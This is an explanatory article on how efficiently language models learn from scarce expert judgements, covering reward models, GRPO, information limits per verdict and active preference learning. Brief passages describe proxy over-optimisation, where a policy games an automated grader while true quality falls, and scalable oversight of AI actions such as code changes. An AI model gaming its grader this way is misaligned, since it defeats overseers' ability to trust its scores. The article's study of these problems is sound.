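# Sample efficiency of training AI models on scarce expert feedback

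## How models learn from expert judgements and why those judgements are scarce

Developers improve language models partly by judging their answers and adjusting the models towards the answers judged to be good. A program can judge arithmetic or computer code. But often only a few specialists can tell a good legal memo, diagnosis or research plan from a merely plausible one, and they read slowly. Sample efficiency here means the performance gained from training per expert judgement. Each score, choice between two answers, critique or correction from an expert counts as one judgement.

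Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied a task of this kind, in which a model reads a proposal for an AI alignment research project and writes a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 directly on a grader's scores for its plans, and it took roughly 100,000 scored plans to achieve strong gains. The grader was a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulating a human expert. If a human researcher spent an hour grading each plan instead, the grading would take 100,000 hours, which is a year of work for fifty people at 2,000 hours each. At $100 an hour, it would cost $10 million for one training run on one task.

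An hour is a reasonable estimate for one expert comparison. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts in the relevant occupation needed over an hour on average for each comparison. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) allotted 45 minutes for each comparison of two research plans. With three experts for each of 100 research goals, the 300 comparisons took 225 hours, all for a single test at the end of the project. Experts were too expensive and slow to use during development, and a frozen copy of the model did the grading in training.

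### Demonstrations, comparisons and the reward model

An expert can teach a model without judging anything it writes. She writes good answers herself, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, write the objective of this supervised fine-tuning as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

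where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the expert's answer, $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces that answer. The model in training goes by the name of policy, since it amounts to a rule for producing answers. Minimising the expression makes the expert's answers as probable as possible.

A model trained to imitate an expert practises only on text that the expert wrote. When it writes on its own, a small mistake leaves it with a half-finished answer unlike any in the demonstrations, which makes further mistakes more likely. Goel and colleagues found that imitation made a small model's plans worse. A stronger model graded the plans against a checklist, and the share of items they satisfied fell from 12.0% before fine-tuning to 3.4% after it. The small model had copied the style of the demonstrations,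 down to the same opening word, but had begun to miss requirements stated explicitly in the question. However, the demonstrations were another model's rather vague summaries of published papers, so this is weak evidence about demonstrations from real experts.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own answers. The model being trained, called the policy, produces a rollout, which is one complete answer or attempt. A person or an automated grader has to give every rollout a reward, and training raises the average reward.

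Scores from people are hard to keep steady, as one reader's 7 is another reader's 5, so developers often show an expert two answers and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, links such choices to a number $r$ for each answer:

$$P(\text{first preferred to second}) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

If two answers have equal rewards, the predicted chance that the expert prefers the first is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and to 88% if it is higher by 2. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as rewards of 103 and 102. A developer collects experts' comparisons and trains a second model, the reward model, to assign the rewards that best predict the experts' choices. The reward model can then score new answers without more of the experts' time.

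The formula assumes that one number per answer is enough to represent an expert's preferences. Suppose an expert prefers plan A to plan B for its rigour, B to C for its cost, and C to A for its originality. No three numbers can reproduce those choices. *Lecture 8*, on the website of Nathan Lambert's book about this kind of training, lists such circular preferences among the known defects of preference data, along with preferences that drift while people are still labelling. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) raise a different doubt in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*. They say that the formula comes from matching players in games, and that it is unclear why it should suit answers when experts make only sparse comparisons among a few of them. However, they also prove a convergence rate for such reward models, which gives the practice some theoretical support.

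### From a score to a change in the weights

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the training step to one line, the policy gradient:

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Moving the weights along the gradient on the right makes rollout $y$ more probable. The advantage $A$ measures how much better $y$ is than the alternatives for the same prompt. The update makes $y$ more probable when $A$ is positive and less probable when $A$ is negative.

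Methods differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which both Ye and Benton and Goel and colleagues used, has the policy write a group of answers to one prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four plans and an expert scores them 40, 50, 60 and 70. The mean is 55 and the standard deviation is about 11.2, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Training makes the plan that scored 70 much more likely and the plan that scored 40 much less likely.

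If all four plans had scored 55, every advantage would be zero and the expert's four hours of grading would not have changed the model. When the scores do differ, GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a plan, so a muddled paragraph in the best plan becomes more likely along with the good ones. Averaging out that mistake requires many more graded plans.

Grades also become outdated as the model trains. GRPO and related methods are on-policy, so they learn from rollouts by the current version of the policy or a very similar one. Lambert describes one to four weight updates per batch of rollouts as common practice. After those updates, training requires new rollouts with new grades. Goel and colleagues had 6,872 research goals in their machine learning training set and sampled eight plans each time they used a goal, so a single pass through the set would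 produce about 55,000 plans.

### Divergence, distillation and over-optimisation

Reinforcement learning can carry a policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers often discourage this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, and the penalty grows with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$,

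$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence measures how much more probable outputs drawn from $P$ are under $P$ than under $Q$, averaged on a logarithmic scale. It is zero only when the two distributions agree. If $P$ gives the next word "control" a probability of 90% and "baseline" 10%, while $Q$ gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37. With $P$ and $Q$ swapped it is 0.51, so the order matters. The penalty also holds back useful change. When Goel and colleagues removed it, the share of checklist items their small model satisfied rose from 23.3% to 29.7%.

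Distillation uses the same divergence for a different purpose. It trains one model (the student) to match the output probabilities or the answers of another (the teacher). When the student matches probabilities, training reduces the divergence between the two models at each token, so the student has a target for every token instead of one number for the whole answer. In context distillation, the teacher's prompt includes extra text, such as an expert's comments, that the student's prompt lacks. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce the effect of that text.

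A reward model, or any other judge that scores rollouts in place of the expert, is a proxy reward model, and training against a proxy eventually makes the policy's outputs worse. For example, a proxy might award one point for each control experiment in a plan. The first plans contain one control, which is too few, so when the policy moves to three, the proxy's score rises from 1 to 3 and the expert's score rises too, say from 4 to 7 out of 10. After more training, the plans list twelve controls, most of them pointless, and the proxy's score is 12 while the expert's has dropped to 3. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy's score keeps rising while the expert's falls. Goel and colleagues saw something close to it at around step 120, when their grader's scores kept rising but diverged from a stronger model's grades. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, and the researchers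 kept the version from step 100.

A proxy does not fully end the shortage of expert judgements, because developers still need some fresh ones to see when the proxy's scores start to diverge from the experts'.

### Expert judgements, rollouts and compute

Claims of "efficient" training can refer to the number of expert judgements, the number of rollouts the policy must produce, or the total compute used by the policy, the proxy and any other model. In the simplest scheme, an expert scores each rollout once, so the number of judgements equals the number of rollouts. Most methods that save expert time do so by using fewer judgements than rollouts.

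In one run, Ye and Benton trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write short stories, with a proxy that graded them using a written guide. The run used about 3,000 judgements from the simulated expert, roughly fifty times fewer than direct training on expert scores, but it recovered at most 35% of the improvement that direct training achieved. The fifty-fold reduction also applies only to expert judgements. The proxy graded every story six times so that the developer could average out its noise. Choosing the guide added more gradings, since testing twenty candidate guides on 800 stories each took 16,000 proxy gradings for a single round of selection, though no additional expert judgements.

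GRPO makes the opposite trade, using less memory but often more graded answers. It drops the additional model that an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), uses to predict the reward and estimate the advantage. Lambert notes that practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt, because each answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to that prompt. This is reasonable when grading is automatic, but when an expert needs an hour to grade each plan, saving memory this way takes up more of the expert's time.

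### What expert time costs in practice

Recent projects show how much expert work these judgements require. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers produced 1,539 scores against written criteria and 1,530 pairwise choices in about 242 hours, or roughly five minutes per judgement. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) took auditors a little over 1,100 hours, including work on the correct answers and grading criteria. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 dialogues in the medical benchmark HealthBench, and calls the cost of this approach prohibitive.

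In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians contributed 919 hours over five months and produced 3,108 accepted sets of grading criteria, at 17.7 minutes each. Each clinician worked about nine hours per month, presumably all they could spare from treating patients. At that rate, the group would need 45 years to supply 100,000 hours.

These projects built or validated tests, whose criteria and answer keys can be reused. But training needs judgements of new answers after every few updates.

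A large company can collect many expert judgements. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reports that more than 260 physicians gave feedback over 600,000 times in two years, and OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports a total of more than 700,000 reviewed responses. In its account of ChatGPT for Healthcare, OpenAI states that this feedback directly informed the training of its models. The first total works out at about 22 responses per physician per week. Collecting 100,000 human judgements is therefore plausible when each answer is a chat reply that a doctor can read in a few minutes. It becomes implausible when each answer takes an hour to review, or when the judgements have to arrive within the weeks of one training run.

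An expert's verdict is not definitive even after an hour of reading. In *GDPval*, two experts agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. That seems high enough to justify using an automated grader, at least until a policy is trained against it.

### Cost per judgement as the oversight problem

AI safety researchers treat the shortage as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems as they become more capable. They usually emphasize the limits of human ability. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), for example, defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. On this view, supervision is difficult because nobody can tell whether the answer is good.

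In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris (2024) argued that the more central case is one where humans could assess any single action of an AI system given enough time, but the system takes too many actions for them to spend that long on each. A developer must therefore set an oversight budget per action, which determines how subtle a flaw the overseers can catch. Progress means getting better oversight from the same amount of human time, or equal oversight from less.

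He concedes that if checking one action would consume the AI project's entire budget, there is no practical difference between "too expensive" and "impossible". His case rests on his view that much of the risk comes from early transformative models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a model could do something dangerous that the project could not uncover even by spending its whole budget, but very plausible that the project could miss the danger with the amount it can spend on a single action. Someone who expects the first dangerous systems to be far beyond human understanding would reject that premise and therefore his conclusion.

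A reader of the post asked what it would mean to understand a single action, since a left turn in a maze is hard to judge apart from the whole route. The reply was that for a maze it is enough to judge where the system ends up and how long it took. When an AI submits a change to a codebase, the reviewer has to rate the change and check that it adds no vulnerability, which may involve reading parts of the surrounding code, the tests and the record of what the AI did. The reviewer therefore judges the finished piece of work, as with a research plan, and spends the time on understanding its context.

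Shlegeris also distinguishes two ways oversight can fall short. Throughput is too low when the budget is too small to buy enough labels, his word for the rewards or preferences the oversight process produces. Latency is too high when labels arrive too late, which he notes makes online training work worse. The two problems need different remedies. Suppose a run needs 100,000 plans, each update uses 64 of them, and a plan takes an hour to grade. The run then needs 1,563 updates, and each has to wait at least an hour for its grades. With 64 experts on call, the run takes 1,563 working hours, about nine months of ordinary weeks. A thousand experts would not shorten it unless the developer made the batches bigger or let the policy train on stale grades.

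The discussion so far has taken the figure of 100,000 as given, but Shlegeris asks how it will change as models grow. If reinforcement learning becomes more sample-efficient in larger models, the best strategy for very capable models might be to collect far fewer labels and spend far more on each. In that case, researchers could still label a few answers themselves, with difficulty, much as they can now develop jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) one at a time.

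*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) tested the trade-off between buying more labels and buying more accurate ones. The study fine-tuned models on yes-or-no versions of standard language tasks, using correct labels from the datasets at a notional price of $1 each and error-prone labels from a much smaller model at $0.10 each. No human experts took part. With a budget of $64 or less, buying only cheap labels produced the most accurate models. A mixture was best between $256 and $512, and buying only correct labels was best from $1,024 upwards. Cheap labels move the model in roughly the right direction, but once it has learned what it can from them, the money is better spent on accurate labels.

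Larger models benefited more from the same number of correct labels, as Shlegeris had suggested. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out the knowledge of a model with 8 billion weights, but the same numbers brought out most of what a 70-billion-weight model from the same family knew. GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, though Mallen and Belrose say that OpenAI's fine-tuning service or the model's earlier training may explain part of that. They call their scaling results weak evidence. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning on questions whose answers the models mostly already knew, whereas Shlegeris was asking about reinforcement learning on work that takes an expert hours to assess.

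## How much one judgement can teach

Larger models may learn more from each label, but no model can learn more from a label than it contains. Information theory measures that content in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. If an expert passes a fraction $p$ of a model's answers, her next verdict carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

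bits. At a pass rate of 50% that comes to 1 bit, the most a pass/fail verdict can carry. It falls to 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, because the verdict is then nearly always the one everybody expected. The length of the answer does not enter the formula, so a verdict on a 50-page report carries no more than a verdict on a single line.

If the 100,000 scores in Ye and Benton's run had each been a pass or a fail, they would have carried at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. That is the size of roughly 2,000 words of plain text.

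Showing the model a correct answer gives it more information than a verdict does. An answer that the model would have produced with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. At 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about eighty times as much as a verdict. Suppose a model has to learn a number between 1 and 1,000. Telling it the number conveys about 10 bits. If the expert only says "right" or "wrong" to each guess, the first verdict carries 0.011 bits and the model needs about 500 guesses on average. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post, reports a gap of this kind in 60 small training runs.

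But if the expert says "higher" or "lower", ten guesses are enough, because each reply can rule out half the remaining numbers. Her replies are no longer than before, so a developer can learn more from an expert by choosing better comparisons.

A ranking carries more information than a single verdict. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so ranking them gives up to $\log_2 24 \approx 4.6$ bits. The expert has to read all four answers, so this is about 1.1 bits per answer read, compared with half a bit per answer when she compares two. A score from 0 to 100 could in principle carry 6.7 bits, but this drops to 2.3 if her scores are so inconsistent that only five levels are distinct.

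The average also combines passes and fails, which can carry very different amounts of information. At a 1% pass rate, a fail carries 0.014 bits and a pass carries 6.6 bits. In *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post that collects researchers' reactions to the one-bit argument, Rishabh Agarwal objects that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights far more than confirming a common one.

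An experiment in *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fits his point. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on logic puzzles that a program could check. Before training, it solved 1.5% of the test puzzles. Learning from successes alone raised that to 24.8%, learning from failures alone left it at 1.5%, and learning from both raised it to 42.6%. On mathematics, where the model began at 40.8%, successes alone and failures alone worked about equally well.

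### The comparison with pre-training

The philosopher Toby Ord bases an argument about the future of AI on the one-bit limit in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, a model predicts the next token of existing text. Each token can convey up to about 16 bits at the start and, by Ord's estimate, about 3 bits once the model has learned what is easy to predict. In reinforcement learning on hard problems, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the rate falls to a millionth of a bit per token.

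A verdict provides even less information when the pass rate is low. The information a model gains per unit of compute is the number of attempts per unit of compute multiplied by the bits per attempt. At a pass rate of one in 100,000, an attempt yields about 0.0002 bits. If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of compute, a model that starts at that rate spends most of its training at pass rates where verdicts provide almost no information. Pre-training doesn't have this problem, because a model learns the most from seeing the next token when its prediction was badly wrong.

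The amount a model has to generate, which is Ord's denominator, matters less when the grader is human. A developer short of expert time can still afford to generate a million tokens, and the expert charges for her own hours, however long the model took to write the answer. How much the model can learn from her verdict depends on how uncertain that verdict was beforehand and how often she gets it wrong.

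### Noise in the expert's verdict

If an expert errs at random on a fraction $e$ of comparisons, and either answer is equally likely to be better, each comparison carries $1 - H(e)$ bits of information, where $H$ is the binary entropy function. An expert who errs on a quarter of comparisons provides about 0.19 bits per comparison, so it takes more than five of these comparisons to match one from an expert who never errs. The experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time. If they erred independently and equally often, each was right about 82% of the time, and each of their hour-long comparisons carried about a third of a bit.

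Small differences between models take many comparisons to detect, even with careful experts. Suppose experts prefer the new version of a model to the old one 55% of the time. Distinguishing this from an even split takes about 780 comparisons, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A 60% preference takes about 194. Training doesn't have to settle each such question, because its updates average over many prompts. But a developer who wants to know whether a particular change helped does need that many comparisons.

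In some experiments, bad labels seem to do little harm to training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,209 mathematics problems and varied the share of wrong answers in the answer key. With a correct key, the model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.9%. It reached 34.6% with 60% of the answers wrong, and 31.2% with 90% wrong.

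This is poor evidence that training can tolerate a careless expert. The researchers changed answers to random nearby numbers, and a model seldom produces the same wrong number. Every attempt at most of the corrupted problems therefore probably scored zero, which teaches the model nothing but does little damage. An expert who mistakenly prefers the worse of two plans, however, pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

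Another test by Wang and colleagues suggests that consistent errors do more harm. They trained a model on a single problem whose answer is about 12.7. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark reached 74.8% with the slightly inaccurate label 12.8, but only 57.0% with the label 4, which the model sometimes guessed and then learned to give. An absurd label that the model never guessed did less harm, with accuracy reaching 64.4%. Collecting more judgements averages out an expert's random errors but only reinforces a bias that experts share.

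### Why training falls short of the limit

Even a perfectly accurate judgement of an answer does not show which parts of the answer led to it, a problem called credit assignment. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so separating the good parts from the bad takes many graded answers. Suppose a research plan involves twenty independent choices, each as likely to be good as bad, and its score is the number of good ones. Any one choice changes the score by 1, while the other nineteen make it vary with a standard deviation of about 2.2. Detecting the effect of that one choice by the standards above would take about 150 scored plans, although the same scores would also help with the other nineteen choices. But an expert who has read the plan closely already knows which choices were bad, and written feedback can direct the correction to the tokens concerned.

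When models are trained on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) found that models were also rewarded for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning. On one group of problems, the reasoning stayed poor throughout training, even as it improved on other problems.

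GRPO also wastes judgements when every answer in a group gets the same score, because the group then produces no update. At a pass rate of 1%, all the answers in a group of eight fail 92% of the time. Even in a group of 64, there is a 53% chance that none pass. In Wu and colleagues' puzzle runs, batches often contained very few problems on which the scores differed. They used a variant of GRPO that can discard uninformative groups and draw a replacement batch. This is sensible when a program does the grading, but a human expert has already spent time grading a group before anyone knows it is uninformative.

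Old judgements also lose their value as the policy changes. A developer can try to reuse an old answer by weighting it by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, but this ratio multiplies across tokens. If the new policy gives each token of a 1,000-token answer 1% less probability, the whole answer becomes about 23,000 times less likely, and its grade barely affects the update. Other old answers receive enormous weights, so a few grades dominate. Developers can cap the weights, but the update then no longer follows the current policy's average reward exactly.

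### Why so few bits can go so far

Reinforcement learning on language models works quickly, even though all of this suggests it should be hopeless. Models go from barely managing a task to doing it reliably in hundreds or thousands of training steps. Large gains can appear within ten steps, whereas ten steps of pre-training achieve almost nothing.

One explanation is that the arithmetic is right but the bits differ in how relevant they are to the task. Pre-training teaches a model to predict every token, including wording that doesn't affect whether a task succeeds, and skill at the task improves as a by-product. The reward in reinforcement learning is about success itself, so nearly all of its information is useful, provided the reward measures the right thing. Pre-training may provide the same useful information, but its updates mix it with far more that is irrelevant to the task.

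Fine-tuning a model on its own successful answers is a good test of whether a method that gets more information from each answer works better. The text comes from the same model as in reinforcement learning, but every token is a target, so each answer provides far more bits. Fine-tuning still tends to do worse than reinforcement learning in practice, which suggests that the difference comes from the objective rather than the amount of information.

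The next part of the explanation, which is more speculative, concerns noise in pre-training. The weights are adjusted to meet thousands of unrelated demands at once, and past some point this creates too much noise for the model to make finer adjustments. When developers lower the learning rate (the size of each step) late in pre-training, the noise falls and performance improves suddenly. Reinforcement learning would similarly reduce the noise for one task, so the model would improve rapidly on that task and little elsewhere.

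But these few bits are enough only when the model is already close to the wanted behaviour. Rewards could not teach a model a language from scratch. The game-playing agents of the 2010s began with no knowledge of the world and needed vast amounts of play to learn simple games. Language models usually begin with most of what they need. When they don't, developers add "mid-training", which is more next-token prediction on text that resembles the task. Mid-training helps the model succeed on some attempts and leaves less for the rewards to change.

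Ord would accept much of this. His essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative grants that learning whether a task succeeded is worth more than learning the wording of a hasty internet comment. He suspects that reinforcement learning makes models very good at the tasks they practise but adds little to their abilities elsewhere. He disagrees mainly about how discouraging the ratio of bits should be.

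Experiments with very small updates support the view that the useful change contains little information. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the guide to a library for training language models, recommends small adapters for reinforcement learning. An adapter is a set of extra weights that the developer trains while leaving the rest of the model frozen. Its reasoning, taken from Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, is that reinforcement learning extracts about one bit per attempt, so the adapter has little to store.

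Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) took this to an extreme in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, training only 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%. The 15-point gain may be somewhat inflated, because the paper's wider benchmark comparison also lists a score of 88.2%, taken from earlier work, for the same model before this training. The paper also notes that Qwen models may have been pre-trained on similar problems. Still, 26 bytes is too little to store the arithmetic these problems require, so the model must have learned most of it before this training.

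A program graded about 90,000 answers during training, with four attempts at each of 7,500 problems in each of three passes through the set. The rewards could have carried up to 90,000 bits, but the trained parameters could store only 208 bits.

### What the limit implies about speed

The one-bit limit sets a minimum number of judgements. Identifying the right behaviour among 1,024 equally plausible candidates takes 10 bits, which requires at least ten perfect pass/fail verdicts, or at least 53 comparisons by the expert who errs a quarter of the time. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proves that, in an idealised problem where reward depends on hidden numbers, each unit of expected reward requires at least 2.9 bits of information about those numbers.

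But nobody knows how many bits separate a mediocre research plan from a good one, or how close any method comes to using all the information in its rewards. As Ord points out, a high limit does not guarantee fast learning either. We therefore cannot conclude from the limit that a task needs 100,000 expert scores. If the necessary change is roughly as small as the one Morris and colleagues found, most of those scores are needed only because of noise, uninformative groups and poor credit assignment, which better methods could reduce.

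In *sft v rl*, Susan Zhang points out that the single bit comes from giving one pass/fail verdict for a whole answer, and that rewards given partway through the answer could supply more. Ord also mentions partial scores, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from even a very fine-grained one.

Measured performance would be better evidence than a ceiling. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to estimate that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from giving a model 100 times more compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on scaling reinforcement learning are thin. Even if the estimate is right, it concerns compute, and a developer cannot convert it into expert hours.

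A success achieved in a few training steps may still have required many judgements, because each step can include many graded answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, each step used 1,024 answers, so ten steps required 10,240 grades. At an hour per grade, that is about five years of full-time work for one expert.

### Training on a single example

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single problem, and its MATH500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems gave the same score. Many other problems, each used alone, worked nearly as well.

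One of the best training problems asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model usually carried out every step except the last, a cube root, so the problem can't have taught it much mathematics.

Training on a single example also takes far more than a single judgement. When trained on the sail problem, the model reached 69.8% on MATH500 at step 60, by which time a program had graded about 61,000 attempts. One reference answer was enough because the program could check every attempt against it without a person reading any of them. A research plan has no such reference answer, so someone must read each new attempt. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method saves no compute and may need more.

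Much of the improvement had little to do with mathematical skill. Training on the full set with a reward for any final answer the program could read, right or wrong, raised the score to 65.0%. The untrained model had often repeated itself at the end of a response without giving a usable answer. Rewarding correct answers added about nine more points. For the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, putting the sail problem and a worked solution in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2%.

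Wu and colleagues later tested whether one example suffices for other models and tasks. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on one selected example and on the full set. SynLogic is the logic puzzle collection described earlier, and Operation is a set of puzzles about unfamiliar mathematical operations.

| Model and test | Untrained | One example | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
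| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

One example helped only where the model could already solve many of the problems given several tries. The full set helped everywhere, even on puzzles that the models almost never solved at first. Tasks can therefore count as "near" even when the initial pass rate is low, perhaps because an average of 1.5% over 35 types of puzzle can include a few types that the model solves more often.

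Random rewards are an even better control because they contain no information about the task. They still raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH500 from 40.8% to 57.5%, so a gain of that size is not enough to show that a model learned from its grades. Random rewards lowered Llama's score on the same test from 32.5% to 26.8%.

Researchers disagree about where such gains come from. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces them to test problems that Qwen models had memorised, and finds no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo models. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards, combined with the usual cap on the size of an update, mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, completed the rest word for word 21% of the time, which is a sign of memorisation. But memorisation cannot explain why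 random rewards raised the model's score on the Operation puzzles from 27.2% to 53.6%, because it never completed any of those puzzles word for word.

Training on SynLogic failed at least partly because the model never solved the selected puzzle. Every group of attempts therefore received equal scores, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Wu and colleagues then tried puzzles that Qwen solved once or five times in sixteen attempts. It mastered each within a few dozen steps and improved on other puzzles of the same type, but not on different types.

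## Choosing which answers an expert compares

An expert spends the same hour comparing two research plans whether they differ in substance or only in wording. When they differ only in wording, her choice gives a reward model almost no information. Active preference learning is meant to avoid such comparisons. The policy generates more answers than the expert will read, which takes only compute, and an algorithm picks the pair whose comparison should be most informative.

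The largest reported saving in comparisons comes from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used a model to simulate the expert throughout. Their policy trained on fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched one trained on 200,000. They project that the saving would reach a thousandfold at a million comparisons.

### Four ways to collect comparisons

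The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion weights that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. It trained on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, summarisation, mathematics, science and other topics, with one comparison per prompt. The simulated expert was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It gave each answer a reward and then chose between them at random, using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the answer with the higher reward sometimes lost, as it would with a person who isn't perfectly consistent.

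To measure progress, the researchers had the trained policy and the starting model answer 1,000 new prompts. The win rate is the average probability that the simulated expert prefers the trained policy's answer, so 50% means no improvement.

They compared four algorithms, which differ in how often the models change and in how the pair is picked.

| Algorithm | Who writes the answers | When the models change | Pair the simulated expert sees |
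|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all comparisons | Two random answers |
| Periodic | The latest retrained policy | After every 25,600 comparisons | Two random answers |
| Online | The current policy | After every 64 comparisons | Two random answers out of sixteen |
| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 comparisons | The two of sixteen whose comparison is most uncertain |

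The problem of outdated grades is extreme in the offline method, because its reward model learns only from the starting model's answers. As the policy improves, it writes kinds of answers that nobody has compared. Periodic retraining reduces the problem, but each round trains both models from scratch on all the data so far, so the compute needed rises quickly as retraining becomes more frequent. The online method adjusts the existing models instead.

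### Disagreement rather than toss-ups

In the information-directed version, the policy generates sixteen answers to each prompt, which form 120 pairs. A single reward model could predict the expert's choice for each pair, but a prediction of 50% could mean either that the answers are equally good or that the model was trained on too little data to distinguish them.

Asghari and colleagues therefore use an ensemble of 100 reward estimates. The estimates share the language model that reads the answer, but each has two small networks of its own, one with fixed random weights and one that is trained. Where there are plenty of comparisons, the trained network learns to correct for the random one, so the estimates converge. They still differ on unfamiliar answers because the random networks differ. The small networks increase the model's size by well under 5% in total.

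For each pair of answers $Y$ and $Y'$ to a prompt $X$, every ensemble member $Z$ predicts the probability that the expert prefers $Y$. The algorithm queries the pair for which these predictions vary most:

$$\arg\max_{Y,Y'} \; \mathrm{Var}_Z\left[\,p(Y \succ Y' \mid X, Z)\,\right]$$

If all 100 members of the ensemble predict 0.5, the variance is 0. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction is 0.4 from the average, so the variance is 0.16. The expert's choice is equally hard to forecast in both cases and gives one full bit of information. For the first pair, that bit reflects only randomness in the expert's choice, while for the second, about 0.53 bits of it help to show which half of the ensemble is right.

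One published example asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and comparing them would teach little. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

A rule that favours pairs predicted to be evenly matched can still work well at the start. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with hidden values and paired them by the score $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance that one item beats the other. The score is highest when $p$ is 0.5. Their method needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons, on average, to recover the hidden values about as well as a Bradley-Terry model did with 17,500 random ones. But every item began with the same rating, so an early prediction of 0.5 mostly reflected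 a lack of data. Once the ratings are accurate, the same score gives the expert pairs that really are equal. The simulation also tested only the ranking of items, not the training of a language model.

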